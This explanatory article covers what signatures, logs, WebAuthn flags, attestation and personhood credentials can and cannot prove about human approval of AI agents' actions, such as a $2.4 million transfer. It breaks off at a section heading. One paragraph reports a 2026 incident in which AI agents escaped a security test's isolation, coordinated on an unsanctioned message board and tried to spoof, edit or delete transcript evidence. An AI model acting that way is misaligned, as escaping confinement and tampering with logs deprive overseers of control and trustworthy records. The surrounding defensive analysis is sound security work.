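# Cryptographic proof of human participation: what signatures and logs can and cannot show

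## Signatures, logs and attestations: the background

Cryptographic proof of human participation is computer-checkable evidence that a person took part in a decision made with or by a computer system. It usually consists of the person's signed approval, a signed statement from the device they used, and a log in which cryptographic checks can reveal later changes. Participation means only that the person performed some act in the process, such as pressing a button. Judgment also requires that the person assessed the case using relevant information and that the outcome depended on their assessment.

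Suppose a company's treasury department uses an AI agent, which is an AI system that acts through software tools. At 17:21 the agent proposes a transfer of $2.4 million. Company policy requires a person to approve any transfer above $100,000, so the request goes to the financial controller's phone. At 17:24 the controller touches the fingerprint sensor, the phone signs the approval, and the payment system releases the money within the minute. Months later, an auditor wants to know whether a person was involved and whether that person decided anything. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), a draft technical standard, works through a transfer of this size with two approvers instead of one.

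The controller may have spent the roughly three and a half minutes before touching the sensor checking the invoice and the account number, or may have finished a phone call and touched it without looking at the screen. The signature would verify in either case, so the auditor can't use it to tell which happened.

### The cryptographic tools

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash or digest. *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires that it be infeasible to find an input that gives a digest chosen in advance, or two different inputs that give the same digest. Adding up the digits of the amount would make a bad hash, because 2,400,000 and 4,200,000 both give 6. With SHA-256, a commonly used hash function, changing one digit in the payment order produces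 a 64-character digest with no visible resemblance to the old one. An auditor who kept only the old digest can therefore tell whether the order now on file is the original.

A signing key, or private key, is a secret number. It has a public counterpart, which anyone may know and which can check what the private key produced. A digital signature is the result of combining the private key with the digest of a document. RSA, one of the three techniques that NIST approves, works in principle on numbers small enough to follow by hand. Let the public key be the pair (33, 3), the private key 7 and the digest 4. The signer raises 4 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder:

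4⁷ = 16,384 = 33 × 496 + 16, so the signature is 16.

The verifier, who knows only the public key, raises the signature to the 3rd power and again keeps the remainder:

16³ = 4,096 = 33 × 124 + 4, which matches the digest.

If someone swaps in a document whose digest is 5, the check fails because it still gives 4. Real public keys replace 33 with a number of more than 600 digits, because anyone who can find that number's prime factors (3 and 11 in the toy case) can work out the private key. NIST does not expect the three techniques to withstand a large quantum computer. Its page *Digital Signatures* lists two replacement standards, which the US Secretary of Commerce approved in August 2024.

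All of this depends on the private key staying secret, and none of it requires a human. NIST defines a signatory as the entity that generates a signature, and an entity as an individual, organisation, device or process. Even a human signer may not have written the text. *Witnessd* (2026), a proposal for recording how a document came about, gives the example of Alice, who signs a text that a language model may have written. Her signature shows that she has the key and commits her to the content, but it does not show that she wrote any of it.

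The arithmetic also doesn't show whose key (33, 3) is. As NIST points out, a stranger with a working key pair could sign a letter and pass it off as the US President's. To prevent this, a certification authority that the verifier already trusts can sign a certificate, which states that a given public key belongs to a given owner. The company in the example might use its own signed directory instead, listing the controller's public key next to the controller's name. If an administrator enters the wrong key there, approvals made with that key will verify as the controller's.

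In a hash chain, each log entry contains the digest of the entry before it, which helps reveal later changes. Suppose entry 41 holds an agent's proposal, entry 42 the approval and entry 43 the payment. If someone later edits the amount in entry 41, its digest changes and no longer matches the copy in entry 42. To hide the edit, the forger must rewrite entry 42, then 43, and so on to the end of the log, and an outsider who kept a recent digest can still detect the rewriting. Large logs often arrange the digests in a Merkle tree, so that a verifier can check one entry without reading the rest. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, proposes linking records of agents' actions in this way and depositing digests on a blockchain outside the operator's control. He claims only that the method shows a record existed by a certain time and has not changed since. The record may have been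 false from the start, and the software may have missed other events.

An attestation is a signed statement by a device or program about its own state or about an event it observed. When the controller enrols, the phone can attest that it keeps the signing key inside a protected chip. With each approval it can attest that someone passed the fingerprint check. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, written by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, describes how a computer builds such statements in layers. Code in read-only memory measures the program that starts the machine, and that program measures the core of the operating system before handing over to it. The bottom layer, called the root of trust, has nothing beneath it to measure it, so a verifier accepts it because someone, typically the manufacturer, vouches for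 it.

The dependence on the device is especially clear with fingerprints. Birkholz and his co-authors note that the device, not the server, compares the finger or PIN with what it has stored. The auditor therefore has only a signed report that some check succeeded, not evidence of the finger itself, and must decide how far to trust the phone's maker.

### Parties and threat models

The agent proposes the action. The approver, who is the controller in the example, must approve the action before it runs. The operator runs the approval service, sends the request to the right person and keeps the log. The operator often also supplies the screen on which the approver reads the request. A verifier checks a signature, attestation or log, usually with no other evidence of what happened. The auditor is a verifier, and so is a payment system that checks the approval before releasing the money.

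A threat model is a description of which parties might misbehave and what each could do. Evidence can prove that an event happened only under the assumptions of such a model, because a dishonest party in the right position can often produce the same evidence when the event never happened.

If the auditor does not trust the operator, the value of a signature depends largely on who holds the signing key. In some older systems, the operator holds it and signs on the approver's behalf after a login. That operator can fabricate approvals, and Schrock advises verifiers to treat these signatures as the operator's assertion. If the key stays in the controller's phone, the operator cannot forge a signature, but it may still obtain a genuine one for the wrong payment by manipulating what the controller sees. An operator with sole control of the directory can also enrol its own key under the controller's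 name.

A thief who has only the phone still needs the owner's finger or PIN to approve anything, but an attacker who extracts the key can sign new approvals and backdate them to before the theft. A verifier who has only the signatures cannot tell these approvals from real ones. The verifier also needs an independent record of the order of events, such as a digest of the log that an outsider received before the theft. Compromised software inside the device is a worse problem, because the auditor's only information about what happened at the phone comes from the phone itself.

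A company can forbid people and agents to approve their own proposals and can require two signatures. Schrock concedes that these rules do not stop two colleagues who collude, one person who controls two enrolled identities, or an approver who acts under coercion. An honest but tired approver may also rubber-stamp a proposal, signing it without assessing the case, and the signature will still be valid. Schrock describes such reflexive approval as "the empirical failure mode of every human-in-the-loop control under volume".

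The threat model should also include the agents under audit, because an auditor has little reason to rely on a log that those agents could have rewritten. Brömme's work was motivated by a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models got around the isolation of an internal security test and reached other organisations' systems. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated and reported that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that there were attempts to spoof, edit or delete transcript evidence.

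### The sequence of claims

Between "this signature verifies" and "a person judged this outcome" lie eight separate claims:

1. The controller's private key produced the signature.
2. A person was at the device at that moment.
3. That person was the controller.
4. The approval covered this transfer, with this amount and this recipient.
5. The controller saw those details.
6. The record contains every relevant event.
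7. The controller understood the transfer and assessed it.
8. The outcome depended on that assessment.

Each claim needs premises that the previous one does not supply. Arithmetic can show the auditor that a key was used, provided that the key stayed secret and the directory is right. Showing that a person was there requires hardware that software cannot trigger by itself. Showing that the person was the controller depends on who enrolled a finger on that phone and who else knows the PIN. Whether the approval covered this transfer depends on exactly what the phone signed. Even a signature over the right data does not show that the screen displayed that data.

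The completeness of the log affects what the controller's approval means. If the controller refused the same transfer twice that morning and the log omits both refusals, the auditor will read the approval quite differently from someone who knows about them. To find the omission, the auditor needs a source outside the log that shows which events to expect.

Understanding takes place in the controller's mind, and the evidence for it has to come from how the controller works. The final claim is about what the payment system would have done if the controller had refused. If it would have paid anyway, even a careful assessment made no difference to the outcome.

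Papers on agent authorization make similar distinctions. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, separate two kinds of non-repudiation, the property that a party cannot credibly deny having authorized something. They write that proving the holder of a key signed is reliably achievable, but proving that a person understood and intended the specific effect is an open problem that more cryptography cannot solve. *Anumati* (2026), on consent in agent protocols, likewise argues that a timestamped acceptance of terms proves that a party agreed, but not that the party understood. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) adds that evidence that someone authorized an action is not evidence that the action took place.

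Surapani and colleagues find that the gap between signature and intent is especially wide when a person approves a broad goal and a chain of agents works out the steps. They suggest either asking a person to approve each consequential action or proving formally that the action falls within the original instruction. The company in the example already asks the controller to approve the exact payment, so nobody has to infer it from a general instruction. The controller may still approve the payment without understanding it.

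### Products and standards drafts of 2026

The question has become urgent because AI agents now act on people's accounts. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that found 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to software. A growing share of these tools take actions. Their review also cites a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems.

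In October 2026, Burt reported in *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity* that the vendor Token had introduced fingerprint authentication for AI agents and that another vendor, Proof, was advancing signed authorization. The same month, Gervais argued in *What proof of human presence must mean when AI agents ask for approval* that biometric checks must establish a person's presence and also link "deliberate approval" to specific actions. A fingerprint reader can help establish presence, but that alone doesn't show that the person deliberately approved a specific action.

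Schrock's *Authorization Evidence Chains* (2026) refers to "a growing family of Internet-Drafts" that define signed receipts for agents' actions. An Internet-Draft is a working document that lapses after six months unless its author renews it, and publication does not make it an IETF standard. The drafts and related proposals do not all offer proof of the same thing. In Nelson's *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (2026), the user signs the limits of the agent's authority and a time window before the agent starts. This is a standing authorization, a signed permission given in advance for a class of later actions that the person does not see one by one. In *Agent Authenticator* (2026), one flag in the agent's signed data means that the agent is acting within a mandate that a person signed earlier, and a separate flag means that a person approved the specific action. An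 auditor who mistook the mandate flag for approval of the $2.4 million transfer would conclude that the controller had approved a payment that the controller may never have seen.

Schrock's own draft became more cautious within a few months. The June version, *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), said that a verifier could confirm that an action "was approved by an authorized human, exactly once". By August, the abstract described binding "an enrolled approver key" to one action. It left whoever runs the directory to link that key to a natural person, and it said that verification does not establish comprehension.

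## From a valid signature to a person at the device

When the auditor checks the approval of the $2.4 million transfer, the signature matches the public key listed under the controller's name. Good signature schemes are unforgeable, meaning that nobody without the private key can produce a valid signature on a new message, so the match is evidence that the corresponding private key was used. To conclude that the controller approved the transfer by touching the phone, the auditor also needs to know who could use the key, whose key it was and what triggered the signature.

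### What unforgeability guarantees

Cryptographers define unforgeability through a game. An attacker receives the public key and may ask for signatures on any messages, choosing each one after seeing the earlier results. The attacker then submits a message m* with a signature σ*, and wins if the signature verifies and m* is outside the set Q of messages that the signer has already signed. The scheme is unforgeable if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning:

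Pr[σ* verifies for m*, and m* ∉ Q] ≈ 0

The toy RSA key pair with public key (33, 3) shows why the definition concerns messages and not digests. Its valid signature on the digest 4 was 16. Anyone can square both numbers and keep the remainders after dividing by 33:

4² = 16

16² = 256 = 33 × 7 + 25

This makes 25 a valid signature on the digest 16, because 25³ = 15,625 = 33 × 473 + 16. The forger never needed the private key. But to use the signature, the forger needs a payment order whose digest is 16, and finding one is infeasible with a secure hash function at realistic sizes. Practical RSA schemes also put the digest into a fixed format before signing, and squaring destroys that format.

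The signer in this game signs whatever the attacker submits. Cryptographers chose this worst case deliberately, since a scheme that survives such a signer will also survive a more careful one. From the guarantee, the auditor may therefore conclude only that someone or something with access to the private key used it on this payment order. To conclude that the controller signed, the auditor needs three further premises:

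- Only the controller could use the key.
- The key listed under the controller's name really was the controller's.
- The controller triggered this particular signature.

### Who can use the key

Public key infrastructure (PKI) links keys to names through certificates issued by certification authorities. Vendors were promoting it as the basis of online commerce when Ellison and Schneier (2000) asked in *Ten Risks of PKI* who is using a key, which a certificate doesn't show. Most people kept their signing keys on ordinary computers, where a virus could reach the keys and a passer-by could use the keyboard. Even if a key sat in a tamper-resistant device, an infected computer might get the device to sign something the key's owner didn't intend.

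Ellison and Schneier also objected to how vendors used the word "non-repudiation". In academic cryptography, it meant that nobody could break the algorithm and forge a signature. Vendors used it to mean that a key's owner is responsible for everything the key signs, and had lobbied for laws to that effect. *Response To "Ten Risks Of PKI"*, a reply posted online, agreed that vendors had oversold PKI but criticized the essay for offering no alternatives.

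Many phones and security keys can now generate a private key inside a protected chip that does not release it, even to the owner. This stops a thief from copying the key off a hard disk, but it does little to stop people from signing with the key if the owner lets them use the device.

Suppose a finance director leaves a security key with an assistant, who touches it whenever an approval request arrives. Nobody has copied the key, and the directory correctly lists it as the director's. The signatures are valid and a person touched the key each time, but that person was not the director. Adding a PIN makes no difference if the assistant knows it. The auditor could discover the arrangement only from other evidence, such as travel records showing that the director was on a plane when the key was used in the office.

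*Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014) requires an "advanced" electronic signature to be uniquely linked to the signatory, to be capable of identifying the signatory and to reveal any later change in the signed data. The signatory must also create it with data that they can, "with a high level of confidence, use under his sole control", which is the kind of custody the auditor would like to find. Unlike NIST, EU law counts only natural persons as signatories, but the sole-control requirement describes what the signatory is able to do with the key. The director in the example could have kept the token in a pocket but chose not to. Whether the assistant's signatures legally bind the director is a separate question.

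Sole control is harder to understand in remote signing, where the signatory never possesses the key. A provider generates the key, stores it on its own server and signs there when the signatory asks. iTeh Standards, a distributor of technical standards, describes the EN 419 241 series as a way to reconcile this arrangement with EU law. The signatory is supposed to be able to protect the key reliably against use by others, even though a qualified provider manages it. To do so, the signatory supplies signature activation data, which unlocks the key for signing. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1567* (2025) sets rules for providers that manage remote signing devices as a qualified trust service.

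With a remote key, the claim that only the controller could use it depends on the activation data and the provider's system. If the controller activates the key with a phone, an assistant who has the phone and its PIN can activate it too. The auditor must also trust that the provider's hardware will not sign without activation, which certification is meant to establish. The auditor cannot check any of this from the signature, because the arithmetic is the same on a server as on a phone.

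### Whose key it is

A certificate can be accurate and still mislead. Ellison and Schneier gave the example of a certificate for John Robinson. The reader may know only one John Robinson, but the certification authority may know many, and the name alone doesn't show which of them has the key. A company can avoid this by using employee numbers in its directory, but it still has to establish that the person who enrolled a key was the employee.

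"Ten Risks of PKI" describes a credit bureau that hoped to use its vast database to identify people online. Identifying a stranger online requires a secret that both sides know, and the bureau had none because it sold its facts about people to others. Companies face a similar problem at enrolment. If an administrator emails the controller a link for registering a new key, the key will belong to whoever opens the email first.

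*Web Authentication*, published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) in August 2026, gives an example of a more careful procedure. It is the current version of WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys and security keys. In the example, an employer mails a worker a preconfigured security key and sends a temporary PIN separately, such as by text message. Someone who intercepts only the parcel cannot use the key. The employer's record is then correct if the parcel and the message both reached the right person.

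Shared accounts can break the link between key and person even when enrolment goes well. Suppose three treasury employees use one account called "payment approvals". If each enrols a separate security key, the auditor can tell their signatures apart, as long as someone recorded who enrolled which key. If all three use the same security key, the signature shows only that someone with access to it approved the payment. WebAuthn allows both arrangements. W3C notes that several people may have access to one account, and one person may have access to several.

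### User presence and user verification

WebAuthn lets a device report whether a person touched it and whether that person passed a local check. The standard calls the device an authenticator, and it can be a phone, a laptop or a separate security key. When the payment system asks for a signature, it sends a fresh random number called a challenge. The browser combines the challenge with the website's address and some other details, hashes the result and passes the hash to the authenticator. After the person touches the sensor, the authenticator signs two pieces of data joined together:

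authenticator data ‖ SHA-256(browser's data)

The authenticator data is normally 37 bytes long: 32 for a hash of the website's domain, one for a set of yes-or-no flags and four for a counter. The authenticator signs this data together with a 32-byte hash of the browser's data, for a total of 69 bytes, which do not include a person's name.

The flags are in the 33rd byte. The lowest bit stands for user presence and adds 1 to the byte's value. User verification adds 4. Two further flags concern the key: 8 means that the authenticator's design allows backups of the key to other devices, and 16 means that a backup currently exists. Some typical values are:

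| Flags byte | In binary | What the authenticator reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 00000001 | Someone touched it or otherwise physically operated it |
| 5 | 00000101 | Someone operated it and passed a check such as a PIN or fingerprint |
| 13 | 00001101 | The same as 5, using a key that can have backups but has none |
| 29 | 00011101 | The same as 5, using a key that has a backup |

The authenticator signs the flags, so nobody can change a 1 (user present) into a 5 (user present and verified) on the way to the payment system without invalidating the signature. But a signature over either value is valid. By default, WebAuthn treats user verification as preferred, so the authenticator performs the check if it can. A payment system that needs the check must require it in the request and then inspect the flag in the response.

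W3C defines the user presence test as a simple interaction, typically a touch, that produces a yes or a no. By definition, the test involves no fingerprint recognition or PIN, so the assistant with the director's security key passes it every time.

User verification is meant to distinguish individual users, but it doesn't identify them to the website. If a key produces two signatures with the verification flag set, W3C takes this to indicate that the same user made both. But it warns that this "user" might be several people, because on some devices more than one person can enrol a fingerprint or use the same PIN.

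For the same reason, the standard forbids websites to rely on the verification flag the first time a key sets it, since there is no earlier verified use to connect it to. Before relying on it later, they should confirm the user by another method of similar strength. The existence of a passkey also does not show that someone touched the device to create it, because a browser may create one without requiring presence or verification if the user has already agreed.

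One fingerprint check might also cover several signatures. Ellison and Schneier raised an early form of this problem with single sign-on, in which a worker authenticates in the morning and the computer handles every later login. If the worker steps away, a passer-by can use the computer as that worker. *PSEA Token Profile* (Yossif, 2026), a draft standard for confirming transactions, requires a separate user verification for every signature. Otherwise, compromised software could prepare a batch of approvals from a single check. The draft therefore rules out smartcards that require the PIN only once and Android keys that stay unlocked for a period after a fingerprint check. Yossif states that even under this rule, the signature does not prove a specific person's identity.

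W3C defines user consent as agreement that includes reading and understanding the prompt. No flag shows whether the user did so, and establishing what the screen displayed is a separate problem.

### What key attestation adds

The flags are only as reliable as the authenticator that sets them. WebAuthn allows an authenticator to be an ordinary program on a general-purpose computer. W3C acknowledges that, in the worst case, the authenticator's reports may be no more trustworthy than the data from the browser.

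Suppose the controller gets tired of interruptions and copies an exportable key to the machine where the payment agent runs. The agent can now sign approvals, and the program that holds the key also fills in the flags. That program could write a 5 even if the machine has no fingerprint sensor. The signature would verify, and it would not be a forgery in the cryptographic sense, because the agent has the real key.

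Key attestation helps the payment system exclude this case. When an authenticator creates a key pair, it can sign the new public key together with an identifier for its own make and model. It typically signs with a separate attestation key, which the manufacturer installed and vouches for with a certificate. The payment system checks the certificate and looks up the model in a source such as the FIDO Metadata Service, an industry list of authenticators and their properties. If that model keeps its keys in protected hardware and sets the verification flag only after a real check, the payment system has reason to trust the flag in later signatures.

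Some authenticators provide no attestation, and others sign the attestation statement with the new key itself. W3C says neither kind gives the website any guarantees about how it operates. Yossif's draft calls a claim of user verification unsupported by attestation "advisory only", and recommends that for high-assurance operations the verifier reject it or require another independent factor.

Attestation describes the device that created the key, which may not be the device that uses it now. A passkey that synchronises through a cloud account can be created on an attested phone and later used to sign from a laptop. When an authenticator creates a key, it permanently sets whether the key can be backed up, and the backup flags include this setting. The company could therefore accept only attested keys that can't be backed up, which would rule out the controller's copy on the agent's machine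 as long as the hardware works as the manufacturer says.

The counter in the authenticator data is a weaker check. Each signature increases it, so if the payment system has already received a count of 57 and then receives 57 or lower, two copies of the key may be in use. A malfunction or signatures arriving out of order can also cause this. If there are two copies, the counter doesn't show which one made the latest signature. Some authenticators leave the counter at zero.

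In the finance director's case, even the best attestation can show only that a genuine security key detected a real touch. It cannot show that the assistant, rather than the director, touched the key.

### Inferring human activity: Not-a-Bot

Security keys require a deliberate action, such as touching a sensor. An earlier research system tried to infer human involvement from ordinary typing and clicking. Gummadi, Balakrishnan and colleagues proposed it in *Not-a-Bot* (2009) as a defence against botnets, networks of hijacked computers that send spam, overload websites and fake clicks on advertisements. The owner of a hijacked computer often sends real email from it, so blocking the whole machine would punish the victim.

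Their design assumes that the operating system and all applications may be under an attacker's control. A small trusted program, the attester, runs beneath them. It has fewer than 500 lines of code and depends on about 30,000 lines in all. Sending an email works as follows:

1. When the computer starts, a security chip measures the attester's code and releases the attester's signing key only if the code is the expected version.
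2. The attester watches the keyboard and mouse directly, without going through the operating system.
3. The email program asks for an attestation and supplies a digest of the whole message.
4. The attester checks how long ago the person last pressed a key or clicked. If the gap is short enough, it signs the digest, a number that prevents reuse and the length of the gap.
5. The mail server checks the signature and the gap, compares the digest with the message and confirms that nobody has used the attestation before.

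Gummadi and colleagues tested the idea on about a month of keyboard and mouse recordings from 328 volunteers at Intel, made in early 2007. They combined these with recordings of real malware and a public collection of more than 100,000 spam messages and 50,000 legitimate ones. They also simulated an adaptive bot that waited for the user to type and then requested attestations for its own spam. Even against this bot, the system cut the spam that got past a tuned filter by more than 92% and blocked no legitimate email. In similar simulations, it gave lower priority to more than 89% of requests in attacks meant to overload a website, and refused more than 87% of automated advertising clicks.

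The 92% figure reflects stricter filtering of mail without attestations, which included most of the spam. Mail filters normally have to be lenient so that they don't block real messages, but this filter could be much stricter because genuine senders could attach attestations. The figure doesn't measure how accurately the system recognises people, and it doesn't mean that a person intended 92% of the attested messages.

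The researchers acknowledged this limit, describing the attester's decision as "guessing the human's presence and intent", since it has no direct access to what the person wants. They considered letting the attester take over the screen and display a question about each email. This would have removed the guesswork, but they rejected it because people find such prompts annoying and eventually click OK every time. They also considered comparing recent keystrokes with the text of the message, but people switch windows and rewrite sentences so often that this became too complicated, so they settled on timing.

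Timing lets a bot "harvest" activity that has nothing to do with its request. While the owner types a letter, the bot can obtain an attestation for a spam message. To limit the damage, the attester leaves at least one second between attestations. The cap is easy to calculate:

1 attestation per second × 3,600 seconds = 3,600 attestations per hour of human activity

This cap seriously restricts spam. Suppose a bot is set to send 30,000 messages in three hours, and the owner is active at the keyboard for 20 minutes of that time. The bot can obtain at most 1,200 attestations, enough for 4% of its messages. The cap gives payment approvals almost no protection, because one harvested keystroke would be enough to approve the $2.4 million transfer.

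*Suppressing Malicious Bot Traffic using an Accurate Human Attester* (Jamshed, Go and Park, 2011) describes an attempt to close this gap. A modified keyboard produces a cryptographic proof for every keystroke, and the attester signs a message only if the keystrokes account for its content. Verifying the proofs for a 10,000-character email took less than 30 milliseconds, although the prototype imitated the modified keyboard in driver software. These proofs are much stronger evidence that somebody typed a message. They would add less to a one-click approval, because the same click could approve a payment of $24 or $2.4 million.

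Gummadi and colleagues also had to accommodate programs that send email when nobody is at the keyboard. Their system lets the user press a special key combination and enter how many future messages a script may send. The later attestations are evidence only that the user authorized those messages in advance.

### Liveness checks and touch tests

A liveness check tests whether a fingerprint or face comes from a living person at the sensor. It may measure depth to detect a photograph, or prompt the person to turn their head. When a phone performs the check, the payment system receives the result only through the user-verification flag. A website that performs the check over a video link must also confirm that the video came from a camera, since software can now generate a convincing moving face.

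A successful liveness check is evidence that a living body was at the sensor at that moment. It rules out a mask or a recording to the extent that it is accurate. It doesn't show which request the person wanted to approve, and a sleeping owner's finger can also pass.

Websites use CAPTCHAs, the puzzles with distorted letters or pictures of buses, to test whether a visitor is human. In *Let The Right One In*, Whalen, Meunier and colleagues (2022) argued that automated solvers had undermined these tests and that harder puzzles mainly burdened people. Most of the researchers worked at Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from automated traffic. They proposed that visitors instead touch a security key or use a fingerprint or face sensor. Their system requests the attestation that the device would produce when registering a WebAuthn key. It doesn't request a username, and it discards the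 new public key after checking the attestation.

In a public demonstration with 1,896 sessions, about half of the attempts succeeded. The task took 10.6 seconds, roughly half as long as a picture puzzle. Of the 93 people who answered a survey, 75% said they were likely to use the new method. These results describe convenience for people who chose to try it, and many of the failures may have had more to do with browsers and hardware than with bots.

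To protect privacy, many devices share each attestation key. Whalen and colleagues cite an industry standard that requires at least 100,000 devices per key, so a website can tell that some device of an accepted model reported an interaction, but not which one. They concede that a machine can press a touch-operated security key, but consider biometric sensors resistant to this. They granted access only if the visitor passed the test and the rest of the request also looked human.

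### Proof of personhood

Proof-of-personhood systems aim to show that an account belongs to a real person and that the person doesn't have thousands of other accounts. World ID, developed by the company Tools for Humanity, scans a person's irises and checks that the person hasn't enrolled before. In 2024, Adler and colleagues proposed a general version called a personhood credential. An issuer gives each eligible person at most one, and the holder can use it on different websites without revealing their identity or letting the websites link their visits.

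Efforts to standardise such credentials are at an early stage. *Human Continuity for HTTP* (Brezun, 2026), a draft from Tools for Humanity, defines how a website could ask for and receive proof that a unique human is behind a request. The same person always produces the same identifier for a given website and purpose, whatever accounts, devices or AI agents they use. The draft leaves the method of verifying humans to companion documents. When Brezun published it in August 2026, he knew of no complete implementation.

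The draft is unusually explicit about the difference between having a human behind a request and having that human take part. It lists three levels of assurance that a website can ask for:

- *Human-approved* means that a human's approval covers the request. The approval can be a setting that the person switched on earlier, so nobody needs to do anything at the time.
- *Human-verified* means that a human responded to a prompt and completed a check, such as entering a PIN. The human need not be the person to whom the credential refers.
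- *Subject-present* means that this person took part when the device generated the evidence. The draft leaves open how a system would establish that.

If the company in the example accepted a proof at the human-approved level, the controller's agent could present it while the controller was asleep. Brezun allows for this, since the party presenting a credential may be an agent acting for a human. The proof would be genuine and would show that one unique person backed the agent. That is the right information for a website that wants to limit each person to one free trial. But an auditor who wants to know about the controller's part in a particular payment needs third-level evidence tied to that payment.

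### Bought and lent human activity

A human response can also come from the wrong person. Gummadi and colleagues reported that some spammers forwarded CAPTCHAs to other websites, whose visitors solved them in exchange for free content, while others paid workers to solve them all day. In both cases, a person solved the puzzle but had no connection to the account it opened. Making the puzzles harder for computers would not have helped, because people were solving them.

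Tying the evidence to a device or a message makes such trade harder. In Not-a-Bot, the attestation comes from a particular machine and covers the digest of a particular email, so a spammer can't collect attestations from strangers and attach them to other messages. But the owner of the machine can still agree to type for someone else, and the researchers say their system does nothing about unwanted traffic that a malicious person creates by hand.

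Credentials limited to one per person have a similar weakness. A holder can lend the phone that contains the credential or complete a check whenever a buyer asks. Repeating the iris scan or fingerprint check would stop a buyer from using the credential without the holder, but a holder who is paid to cooperate could still complete the check. Brezun accepts that uniqueness does not eliminate abuse but changes the attacker's problem from creating accounts to "obtaining access to distinct verified humans".

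How much this helps depends on how many humans the attacker needs. Someone who wants 10,000 accounts on a service that allows one per person must find 10,000 people willing to cooperate, which may cost more than the accounts are worth. A single approval takes only one cooperative person, such as an assistant who already has the director's security key.

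## Binding an approval to one exact action

Even if the auditor is certain the controller touched the phone at 17:24, the touch is evidence about the $2.4 million transfer only if the phone signed data that identifies the transfer.

A login record shows only that someone passed a check earlier in the day, not that they approved a particular action. Schrock gives the example of business email compromise, in which a fraudster might pose as a supplier and talk an employee into changing the supplier's account number. The employee is logged in, has permission to edit supplier details and uses the normal screen, so checking the session reveals nothing wrong.

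When someone clicks "Approve" on a payment, the system may store only a database row with the approver's name, a request number and a time. The operator's administrators can edit that row or the payment that the request number refers to, and an auditor has to take the operator's word that they did neither. With a signed approval, the auditor can check the payment details independently, because the signature covers a digest computed from them.

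### From the payment order to the signature

In Schrock's format, the agent first writes the transfer as structured data called an Action Object, which contains the type of action, the payment's number in the treasury system, the amount, the currency, the agent's identifier, the policy that applies and the time of the request. The recipient's account number can appear as a digest of the number and some random data, so that someone who later obtains the receipt cannot find the number by trying every possible account. The payment system has both the account number and the random data, so it can recompute the digest.

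The same data can take many forms:

```
{"amount":"2400000.00","currency":"USD"}
{ "currency": "USD", "amount": "2400000.00" }
```

Both lines describe the same sum, but SHA-256 works on characters, so their digests differ. The phone and the payment system therefore need to agree on one way of writing the data, called a canonical form. Schrock uses the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, which removes the spaces between items and sorts the names.

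Yossif, whose draft uses the same scheme, warns that small differences in how devices format data can break it. One sorting option in Apple's software ignores capitalization and puts "endedAt" before "endReason", while the scheme puts "endReason" first. Devices that sort differently would compute different digests for the same data, and the verifier would reject a genuine approval. The same number can also be written in different ways, such as 2400000.00 and 2.4e6, so Yossif requires amounts to be either text or whole numbers of the smallest unit, such as cents.

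Two programs can also interpret an ambiguous file differently. Suppose an Action Object lists "amount" twice, first as $24 and then as $2.4 million. The phone might display the first value while the payment system pays the second, and both would compute the same digest. Schrock requires software to reject any file with a repeated field name.

The approval service then puts the digest of the Action Object, called the action hash, into a second piece of data, the Authorization Context. This adds the conditions under which the approval counts:

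| Condition | In the example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Policy hash | Digest of version 12 of the rules for wires over $100,000 | Use of the approval under a different version of the rules |
| Audience | Web address of the payment system | Use of the approval at another system |
| Nonce | At least 128 random bits | Confusion between this approval and any other |
| Expiry | 17:36:05, fifteen minutes after issue | Use of the approval later |

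In ordinary WebAuthn, the phone answers a random challenge. Here the challenge is the digest of the Authorization Context, which is different every time because the context contains the nonce. The payment details therefore pass through three hashes before the phone signs:

action hash = SHA-256(Action Object)

context hash = SHA-256(Authorization Context, which contains the action hash)

signature = Sign(authenticator data ‖ SHA-256(browser's data, which contains the context hash))

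Schrock's version of the transfer needs two approvers, which allows another attack. Suppose the controller approves at 17:24 and the treasurer refuses. At 17:28 the approval service resends the same request, and this time the treasurer approves and the controller refuses. Neither attempt got two approvals, but someone could combine the controller's approval from the first attempt with the treasurer's from the second. To prevent this, the payment system or another component it trusts issues a fresh random value for each attempt, and both approvers sign it, so signatures from different attempts contain different values. Approvers also sign their refusals, so a refusal is as hard to alter as an approval.

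The signed data may also include the agent's explanation, in up to 280 characters, of why it is asking a person. The controller's signature covers this text but shows only that it was included. Schrock tells verifiers to treat the explanation as the agent's unverified claim and forbids companies from relaxing their rules because of it.

### Changed, late and repeated approvals

Suppose that after the controller signs, someone changes the amount from 2400000.00 to 2900000.00. The payment system recomputes the action hash, gets a different digest from the one in the Authorization Context and rejects the payment. The attacker can copy the new digest into the context, but this changes the context hash, which no longer matches the challenge in the browser's data. If the attacker also replaces the challenge, the signature becomes invalid, and creating a valid one requires the controller's private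 key.

This property is called action binding, and it covers only what the Action Object contains. If the object has no invoice number, a dishonest employee can file a different invoice with the payment afterwards, and the approval will still verify.

Suppose nobody changes anything, but a network fault delays the approval until 17:40. The signature still verifies, because verifying it doesn't involve the time, so the payment system has to compare the expiry time with its own clock and refuse the payment. HARP Protocol's *HARP-CORE Specification*, another draft format for approving AI agents' actions, recommends allowing 60 seconds for differences between clocks. An auditor who examines the receipt months later has to check that the recorded times of signing and payment approval, 17:24:40 and 17:25:02 in Schrock's example, fall inside the fifteen minutes, and has to rely on those times being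 accurate.

A replay is harder to detect. At 17:30, a faulty program sends the payment system the same approval that the system accepted five minutes earlier. The amount is right, the approval has not expired and the signature is valid. The payment system can reject the replay only if it has a record of already using that approval.

The system must also look up the approval and mark it as used in one indivisible step (an atomic operation). Otherwise, if two copies arrived together, the system might look up both before marking either, and the company would pay $4.8 million. HARP Protocol's design requires the system to remember each used approval at least until its expiry time plus the clock tolerance. After that, the expiry check stops a replay.

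### Why a receipt cannot prove one-time use

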